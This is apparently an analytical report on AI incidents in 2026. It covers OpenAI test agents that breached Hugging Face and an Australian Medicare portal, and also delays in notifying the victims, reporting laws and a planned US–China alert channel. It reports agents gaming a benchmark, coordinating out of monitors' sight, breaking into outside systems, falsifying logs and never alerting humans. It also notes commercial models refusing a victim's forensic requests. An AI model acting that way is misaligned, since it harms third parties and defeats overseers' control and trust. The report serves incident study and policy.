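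If Michael had emailed Amodei in January to ask what the employee meant, he could have had a written answer before the story reached the press. If both sides had approved a summary of the December meeting, it would have shown whether Anthropic was offering exceptions or demanding a phone call. Either step would have taken a day or two.

A written answer about the raid would still have been weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because a company that planned to obstruct the next operation could send the same reassurance. But the Pentagon controls the systems Claude runs on, so it could check the claim that Anthropic can't shut the model down. It could also test whether a model refuses the tasks that matter most, and it already does some of this testing before approving each new version.

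Direct contact did work on a matter where both sides wanted much the same thing. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, before letting anyone outside the company use it. Later that month, Amodei and the White House discussed working together on the model, and news organisations reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

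The two sides disagreed about whether a company may forbid something that the law allows, and no record of a conversation could have settled that. Clearer messages might even have ended the partnership sooner, because each side would have learned by Christmas that the other would not give way. The Pentagon could then have begun replacing Claude before the raid, with the help Amodei was offering and without calling Anthropic a threat.

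## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems but could not identify it. The intruder was a group of several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, also sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company detected or responded to the breach, so the dates on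 which OpenAI learned of events come mainly from OpenAI itself.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran them in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs of trouble, and its own report supports this. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to ExploitGym agents passing notes through a server meant to supply them with software, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server,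 and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

At that point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had found it more than a week earlier. Similarly, Norway's letter about its rocket had not reached the radar crews.

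The alerts were also ambiguous. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so a warning that agents are probing a network is about as likely during a normal test as during an escape. This may be why nobody stopped the run in June.

### Who knew what, and when

The agents first obtained private data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. By Monday they had run their own commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

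| July | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew | What governments knew | Explanations Hugging Face's evidence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | An intruder had entered; it cut off access | Nothing about the breach | No public record | Criminals, a state or a stray agent |
| 16 | An AI agent system was responsible, model and operator unknown | What Hugging Face published | Police had a report of an intrusion | The same |
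| 19 | No public change | Agents had attacked its own systems; it saw no link to Hugging Face | No public change | The same |
| 20 | Its evidence matched OpenAI's | Its agents were the likely source | No notice from OpenAI on record | OpenAI's agents, by accident or design |
| 21 | OpenAI's public account | The same | OpenAI's public account | An accident, if OpenAI was telling the truth |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model was behind it. It suggested that the model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one (which anyone can download and run) that had no safeguards.

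Neither was right, because the main culprit was an internal research model that its own developer was testing, a possibility Hugging Face did not list. The coding agents in Anthropic's experiment similarly failed to consider that other agents might have different instructions. Hugging Face had better reasons for its assumption, though. Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group was using Claude for espionage, so a deliberate attacker using someone else's model was a realistic explanation.

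Commercial AI models also misread Hugging Face's requests for help. When the company asked them to analyse the intruder's commands, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The company does not say how long the refusals delayed its analysis.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face later reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, though OpenAI's report does not give a date. If investigators had already seen the name by the 17th, they could have taken the enquiry for a culprit's attempt to learn how much they knew.

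Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that had broken into more of its internal systems. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside account. On 20 July they warned Hugging Face about the leaked credentials so that it could replace them, but did not yet admit to the breach. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder in its own systems had taken them. It had also come across the same outside account.

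In that exchange, the companies worked out in a day what neither had been able to work out alone. The match was strong evidence because each company had found its half independently. The exchange also shows that the nine-day delay between the first theft of data and OpenAI's notice came almost entirely from late discovery. On the morning of the 20th, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach only to an agent system of unknown origin, and OpenAI went public the next day.

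Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first account, which described one of the two models involved as "pre-release". The August report corrects this, saying OpenAI never intended to release that model. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public in a version with more safeguards.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. In its account of its response, OpenAI names the companies it contacted and the outside experts it hired, but no government. Neither company describes any official reaction that week. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Unless someone told them privately, the police had an unsolved case until OpenAI's announcement.

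OpenAI has since promised faster internal alarms. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging dangerous behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but incidents are easier to catch in hindsight. The plan only briefly covers telling outsiders. OpenAI says it will clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline.

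### How one agent's message became a reason for others

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and left a note asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of them were stuck for the same reason. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

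The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But after reading a research paper about ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would also examine how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways around the check they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

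Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face. A second agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds abandoned other projects to take part. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Unlike Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents, which did not check each other's claims, these agents had checked that the method worked, but they were much less careful about whether they should use it. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

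Anderson argues that reasoning like this spread the behaviour through the group, but he is unsure how strong the effect was. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them an excuse to cheat more than a reason to want to. He also considers another explanation, that the group behaved worse than its individual members even if belonging to it did not change them.

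The investigators' figures give some support to his caution. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, nearly all wanted information about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group and 25 had an assignment from another agent. A better test would give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a message board, but neither report describes such a test.

OpenAI's training may have made the agents too ready to follow each other. The company had trained them to work in teams through an official tool, but found that they had sometimes improvised other channels during training and been rewarded for it. An agent with that experience could easily treat a note from an unknown agent as a legitimate assignment.

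Some agents treated silence as permission. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Objections made in time could stop an action. Another agent had found email credentials in a system the group had broken into, and asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A third agent refused on ethical grounds, and the email was never sent. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

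None of the agents alerted a human. A search of the records found only three to six that considered it, and some wrote that they had no way to do so. Giving agents an obvious way to report trouble would be an easy precaution, and a single report on 8 July would have reached OpenAI three days before the breach.

When Hugging Face finally revoked the stolen credentials, at least one agent attributed the error message to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait. Blocking an intruder may therefore fail to signal resolve to an agent that mistakes the block for a service problem.

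### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. OpenAI's report emphasizes answers more, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

The evidence for the investigators' ranking is fairly thin. They used AI models to classify the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The models labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. They labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

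Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did the classification, and other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that the classifiers tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They could not rule out that the classifiers had misled them, although they found no case of one lying.

Both motives concern passing a test, and neither involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. For the company, this matters more than the order of the motives. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI did not intend the breach, but the agents acted deliberately, and many of them knew that they had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems.

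### Why such a breach could pass for a state attack

Investigators usually attribute an intrusion by combining clues, none of which is conclusive alone. AI agents weaken most of them.

| Clue | What it often suggests | What it would have suggested in July |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and accounts | Where the intruder works, or a link to earlier attacks | Customers of other online services, whose accounts the agents had used without permission |
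| Skill | A state, if the intruder exploits several unknown flaws | A state |
| Timing | The intruder's time zone, or a wish to avoid office hours | Someone who waited for the weekend |
| Material taken | Whether the intruder wants money, secrets or disruption | Someone interested in tests of hacking skill |
| Labels and messages | The intruder's language and habits | A routine technical change, because agents gave hostile code harmless descriptions |

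The intruder's skill is likely to be the most misleading of these signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states are behind 80 of every 100 intrusions that show this much skill. If AI agents let companies and ordinary criminals cause another 100, the states' share drops to 40%, although no state has changed its behaviour. An analyst still using the old figure would be twice as confident that a state was responsible as the evidence justifies.

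The material taken was more informative, because the agents went after datasets connected with cybersecurity tests, which a foreign intelligence service might want but a thief probably would not. Such a service would also explore a network cautiously without breaking anything.

Some clues pointed directly to OpenAI. Hugging Face's defences had rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But a hacker could have taken over that server, or used it to frame the company. Only OpenAI's records could show what had happened on it.

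Knowing who operated the agents also does not establish what the operator intended. OpenAI's admission was somewhat credible because it damaged the company, which then gave the outside investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning that would be hard to invent. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, accepted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record.

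A government dealing with a company from a rival country would probably want evidence that depended less on the company. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted there. The agents had also tampered with some of the records. To fool the scorer they imagined, they developed a way to make a record show a different command from the one they ran. They falsified at least 96 records this way, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but subtler ones would be harder to detect.

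There is no record of any government blaming another for the breach, or of anyone retaliating. The fear is that a future incident could escalate. In 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described a hypothetical case in which one state uses agents to attack networks and another uses agents to defend them. The attacking agents learn that more aggressive methods get them further, while the defending agents learn that active defence works better than passive protection. SIPRI warns that without human oversight, the two could drive each other into a spiral of cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

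Only OpenAI's agents were attacking in the Hugging Face breach, so it did not test this. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not strike back. An automated defender with permission to disable the source of the attack might well have hit Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's system as a staging post. To Modal and its customer, that would have looked like an unprovoked attack by Hugging Face.

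Victims could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Now that a real test has gone this badly wrong, a state behind such an attack can more plausibly claim that one of its companies lost control of an agent.

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during one of the institute's tests. According to Anderson, the model pressed the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. It also coordinated with agents in other runs of the test and used accounts they had created. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later had to clarify that this incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

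In the AISI case, the tester announced what had happened, whereas Hugging Face had to discover its intruder itself. A government was also running the AISI test. A foreign investigator who traced the malicious code to AISI would have been right that a state's agents were responsible, but wrong to conclude that the state had ordered an attack.

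## Late notice of the Australian Medicare breach, and legal reporting deadlines

After its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched its older records for similar cases. In August it found a break-in at an Australian government website, but waited about a month before telling the organisation concerned.

### From a research question to a government server

In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental, internal-only model on research questions, to make it better at finding and interpreting public information. One task, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. It ran the model without the full set of safeguards its public products have.

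Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November. An agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back.

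OpenAI and the Australian government both say they have found no sign that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared it to something behind a fence that was not very high. But it worried him that the agent had climbed the fence without anyone asking it to, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

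An intruder preparing a longer operation might well begin the same way, by reading the settings and checking whether it can write to the server. If Services Australia had noticed the activity in June, it would have had an ambiguous signal with no explanation, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. But nobody in Australia noticed, and by the time the government heard about the intrusion, it also had an admission that the intrusion was an accident.

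| Australian time, 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Marles | 74 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email | 84 |
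| 15 September | Staff confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York | 97 |

Most news reports give the delay as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. The first date is in US time and the second in Australian time, so the true interval was about 83 days. Similarly, Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) says OpenAI learned of the breach on 11 August, which may well be the same day that the Australian documents give as 12 August.

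OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have saved more time than prompt reporting, though public criticism has mostly concerned the 29-day delay.

### An incident notice that looked like a tip-off

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public can report security problems. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained how the model had got in, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said staff checked the inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

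Staff treated the email much like any stranger's report of a website vulnerability. They tested whether the vulnerability was real, which took until 15 September, and then reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. This was sensible for a tip-off, but the more important news was that a foreign company's agent had already exploited the vulnerability. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

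Like Norway's letter about its rocket, the email did not go straight to the people who needed to act on it, and the sender didn't check that they had received it. OpenAI would have needed only a few minutes to phone Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator and then ask for written confirmation.

The email also said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a public apology dated 28 September, accompanied a fuller account of the breach. That account, as IT-Online reproduces it, contradicts the email by listing credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the intervening 18 days, but the later list does not mention the earlier claim, so a reader who compares the two has to guess whether the first was an honest mistake.

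### How Canberra read the delay

Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and said publicly that OpenAI had taken "way too long". He also called the way it gave notice unacceptable. Marles said the breach was unintended, and Australia did not treat it as an attack by OpenAI or the United States. The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

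OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

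This is believable, though perhaps incomplete. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and its agents had visited several Australian sites with very different results. A company that wanted to hide the breach could also have simply stayed silent. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

But the explanation doesn't account for the whole month. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and it could have sent a one-paragraph warning before it finished investigating the other sites. Almost three weeks later, on 1 September, Altman met Marles and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News. It is not public whether Altman knew about it by then. If he did not, news of the breach travelled as slowly inside OpenAI as it later did inside the Australian government.

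How an observer judges the delay also depends on what else OpenAI had not disclosed. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which shared tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way to get around the deletions.

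OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity. The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that staff found it and shut it down.

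OpenAI emailed Services Australia within days of that story. The timing may be a coincidence, since the review that found the Medicare breach had begun much earlier. But a suspicious official could reasonably wonder whether publicity had prompted the email. A prompt notice in August would have prevented this suspicion.

The wiki case also shows that some governments get information from AI developers more easily than others. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. This may be because European law imposes a reporting duty, while the members of Congress had only sent a letter. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived,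 so OpenAI may have filed it only after the press had the story.

### What the reporting laws would have required

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

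The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The third is loss of control over a model, if death or injury results. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

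The Medicare breach almost certainly fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got past Services Australia's defences, but nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The German wiki is a closer case, because agents there were sharing ways to hide from monitors, but a lawyer would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

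New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version borrows most of California's definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor's office described the clock as starting when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that reading, a company still "validating the facts" can say that it has not yet determined anything. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also started the clock when a developer learned facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which is much harder to postpone.

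That earlier bill also had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. No user had asked the Medicare agent to break in. It is debatable whether reading settings on a statistics server shows a greater risk of mass casualties, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider the question.

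In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets a limit of 15 days, or two days for the worst cases. The code is voluntary, OpenAI has signed it, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the article. Nolan attributes the limits to Article 55, which doesn't contain them.

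The code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It also covers cases where the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

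The Medicare breach could plausibly have fallen under the five-day rule if the portal had been European. The main counterargument is that the intrusion was not serious, since the portal held aggregate statistics. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. OpenAI's report on the wiki suggests that the company does not always rely on that exclusion.

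The table below applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, assuming that the law was in force and covered the model, and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | Notice due | Would the breach have qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | Almost certainly not |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Arguably |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
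| EU code, harm to property or rights | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |
| What OpenAI did | None applied | 10 September | |

The longest of these deadlines expired two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. A developer could have met all of them without telling Services Australia about the breach, because all three laws require reports to a regulator and none requires the developer to notify the organisation its model broke into. California's office may pass a report to the US federal government, but it has no duty to alert Australian officials.

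The rules also differ in what a report must contain. In California, it must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the developer was using the model internally, all of which would fit on a page. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause. The full list could take weeks to complete, but developers can supply some of it later.

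California, New York and the EU all limit what outsiders can learn from the reports. California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. New York has similar protections, and the EU's confidentiality rules cover trade secrets and security-sensitive information. Secrecy makes companies more willing to admit faults and keeps criminals from learning about unrepaired flaws. But it also means that another government that finds an unexplained intruder can't check whether a developer has already admitted responsibility.

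These laws measure incidents mainly by the harm they do, which is natural for laws about catastrophic risk, but harm is a poor guide to whether a government will misread an incident. An agent that quietly copies files from a foreign defence ministry might injure nobody and cause no financial loss, yet look like espionage. A rule meant to prevent escalation would need to separately require reports of unauthorised access to a government's systems, whatever the damage.

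### Early, late and unimportant notices

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". That is clearly right in this case, but partial information is often wrong. Hugging Face's first guesses about its intruder were wrong, and so was part of OpenAI's first account of that breach. The email to Services Australia seems to have been wrong about the credentials, even though it followed a month of checking.

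An early mistake can cause harm if the receiver acts on it. Suppose OpenAI had written on 12 August that no credentials were involved. Services Australia might have repaired the flaw and left its passwords unchanged, so anyone who obtained the credentials could still have used them. If OpenAI had said it did not yet know whether credentials were involved, the agency would have changed the passwords as a precaution.

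A low threshold for reporting causes a different problem. OpenAI's statement of 28 September covers four Australian organisations whose cases differed greatly.

| Organisation | What OpenAI says happened |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files |
| Victorian Department of Health | Agents used an exposed access key; OpenAI is unsure how much of the data should have been accessible |
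| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | The model used a public tool, which returned configuration details and operational logs |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Attempts to get round access controls failed; what agents downloaded appears to have been public |

Few people would want a minister woken at night over the fourth case, but the same agent's failed attempt on the institute came just before the Medicare breach. A prompt warning about that attempt might have helped someone catch the breach. People often can't tell that an incident is unimportant until they learn about a later one.

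By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to tests from November 2025. If every developer reported every blocked request, the recipients could not keep up.

Suppose an office can check 20 notices a day but receives 30. After 30 working days, 300 notices are waiting, so a new one will wait 15 working days if the office handles them in order. A law that cuts the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would save less time than the queue adds. The office therefore has to sort notices as they arrive, which it can do only if each one states near the top how serious the sender thinks the incident is.

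Data-protection law provides some evidence of over-reporting. In 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave organisations 72 hours to report many kinds of personal-data breach. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, deputy commissioner at the British regulator, said its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. Those callers learned where the threshold was, but their calls took up time staff could have spent on serious breaches.

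### A short first notice, then corrections

The usual remedy is to split the report into stages. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations such as hospitals and energy companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant cyber incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month after that. The early warning must say, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, so the receiver gets at least a tentative answer on the first day to the question that matters most for escalation.

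The EU's code for AI models works similarly. After the initial report, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California permits an amended report but does not require one, which is a weakness because a first report that turns out to be wrong may be worse than none.

A staged notice of the Medicare breach might have looked like this. The first two columns illustrate what OpenAI could have sent in August, not necessarily what it knew then.

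| Statement in the first notice | Stated confidence | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Our model entered your portal on 19 June without permission | High; our logs show the commands | None needed |
| Nobody told it to break in | High; the task is attached | Access for investigators to the model's full record |
| It did not take credentials | Low; we are still checking, so change them now | Correction: it did retrieve credentials |
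| It may have entered other Australian systems | Unknown | A list of the organisations, with what happened at each |

The third row shows why an update should name the statement it replaces. If the sender only issues a new version, receivers who relied on the old one may miss the change, or notice it and suspect that the sender hoped nobody would. An explicit correction also slightly hurts the sender by drawing attention to its mistake, which makes the rest of the notice somewhat easier to believe.

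Companies find it hard to state their confidence honestly, partly because their lawyers favour phrases like "we found no evidence", which remains true however little the company has looked. In a first notice, the sender should therefore say what it has checked. The receiver can rely on a statement such as "We have read all the commands the model ran and none requested credentials", but learns very little from "no evidence" after a partial search.

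Air-accident investigators have reported in stages for decades. Under international rules, they normally send a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident and aim to publish the final one within a year. This gets urgent facts to airlines and manufacturers quickly, but it can't stop people from drawing conclusions too soon. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025, investigators wrote in their preliminary report that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position seconds after take-off, but they didn't explain why. Many journalists treated this as proof that a pilot had done it deliberately, and the head of the American accident investigation agency called such coverage premature.

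A first notice about an AI agent could have the same effect. If a developer told a foreign government only that its agent had entered a ministry's network, the government might assume the worst about the reason. The sender should therefore say early what it does and does not know about intent, and when it expects to know more.

OpenAI says it now plans to notify affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understands an incident, and to send regular updates. Kwon said that about a week before the hearing, the company's new monitoring had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. One prompt notice, sent while the company was preparing to face a parliamentary inquiry, is only modest evidence of a lasting change.

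OpenAI's written policy is less clear. On 16 September, six days after the Medicare email, the company published a framework for reporting model misbehaviour, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". It is reasonable to delay publication while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but that does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

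Whether companies send such warnings will depend partly on what happens to those that do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company expects a hidden breach to have a 10% chance of becoming public. It would lose 100 if that happened, and 20 if it reported the breach itself. Hiding the breach means an average loss of 10, so the company does better by staying silent. Reporting becomes the better choice only if the loss from reporting falls below 10 or the loss from exposure rises above 200. Australia's review of possible offences is understandable, but other developers will notice that OpenAI's own email led to it.

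American aviation partly addresses this with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection does not cover crimes. The system has collected more than two million reports, although nobody can say precisely how much of aviation's improved safety is due to them.

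The ten-day limit would work well for AI incidents because it rewards people for reporting promptly, not just for reporting. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have earned some leniency by writing to Services Australia before 22 August, but not by waiting until September. NIS2 partly does this by providing that notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and the government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". The government could also set expectations for its own conduct, starting with a staffed contact point for developers. OpenAI's email sat in an unopened inbox for almost 36 hours, even though Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock.

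## The planned US–China channel for AI incidents

Australia accepted that the Medicare breach was an accident, and its alliance with the United States made that easier. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's agent in its network would have much less reason to believe the company, as would an American agency dealing with a Chinese company. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had published how the channel would work.

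### From a proposal to an announcement

The idea of an emergency channel predates the summer's breaches. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials quietly discussed one before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted a way to communicate, not anything like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had been asking to reopen that issue. The Chinese side confirmed that AI had come up but did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

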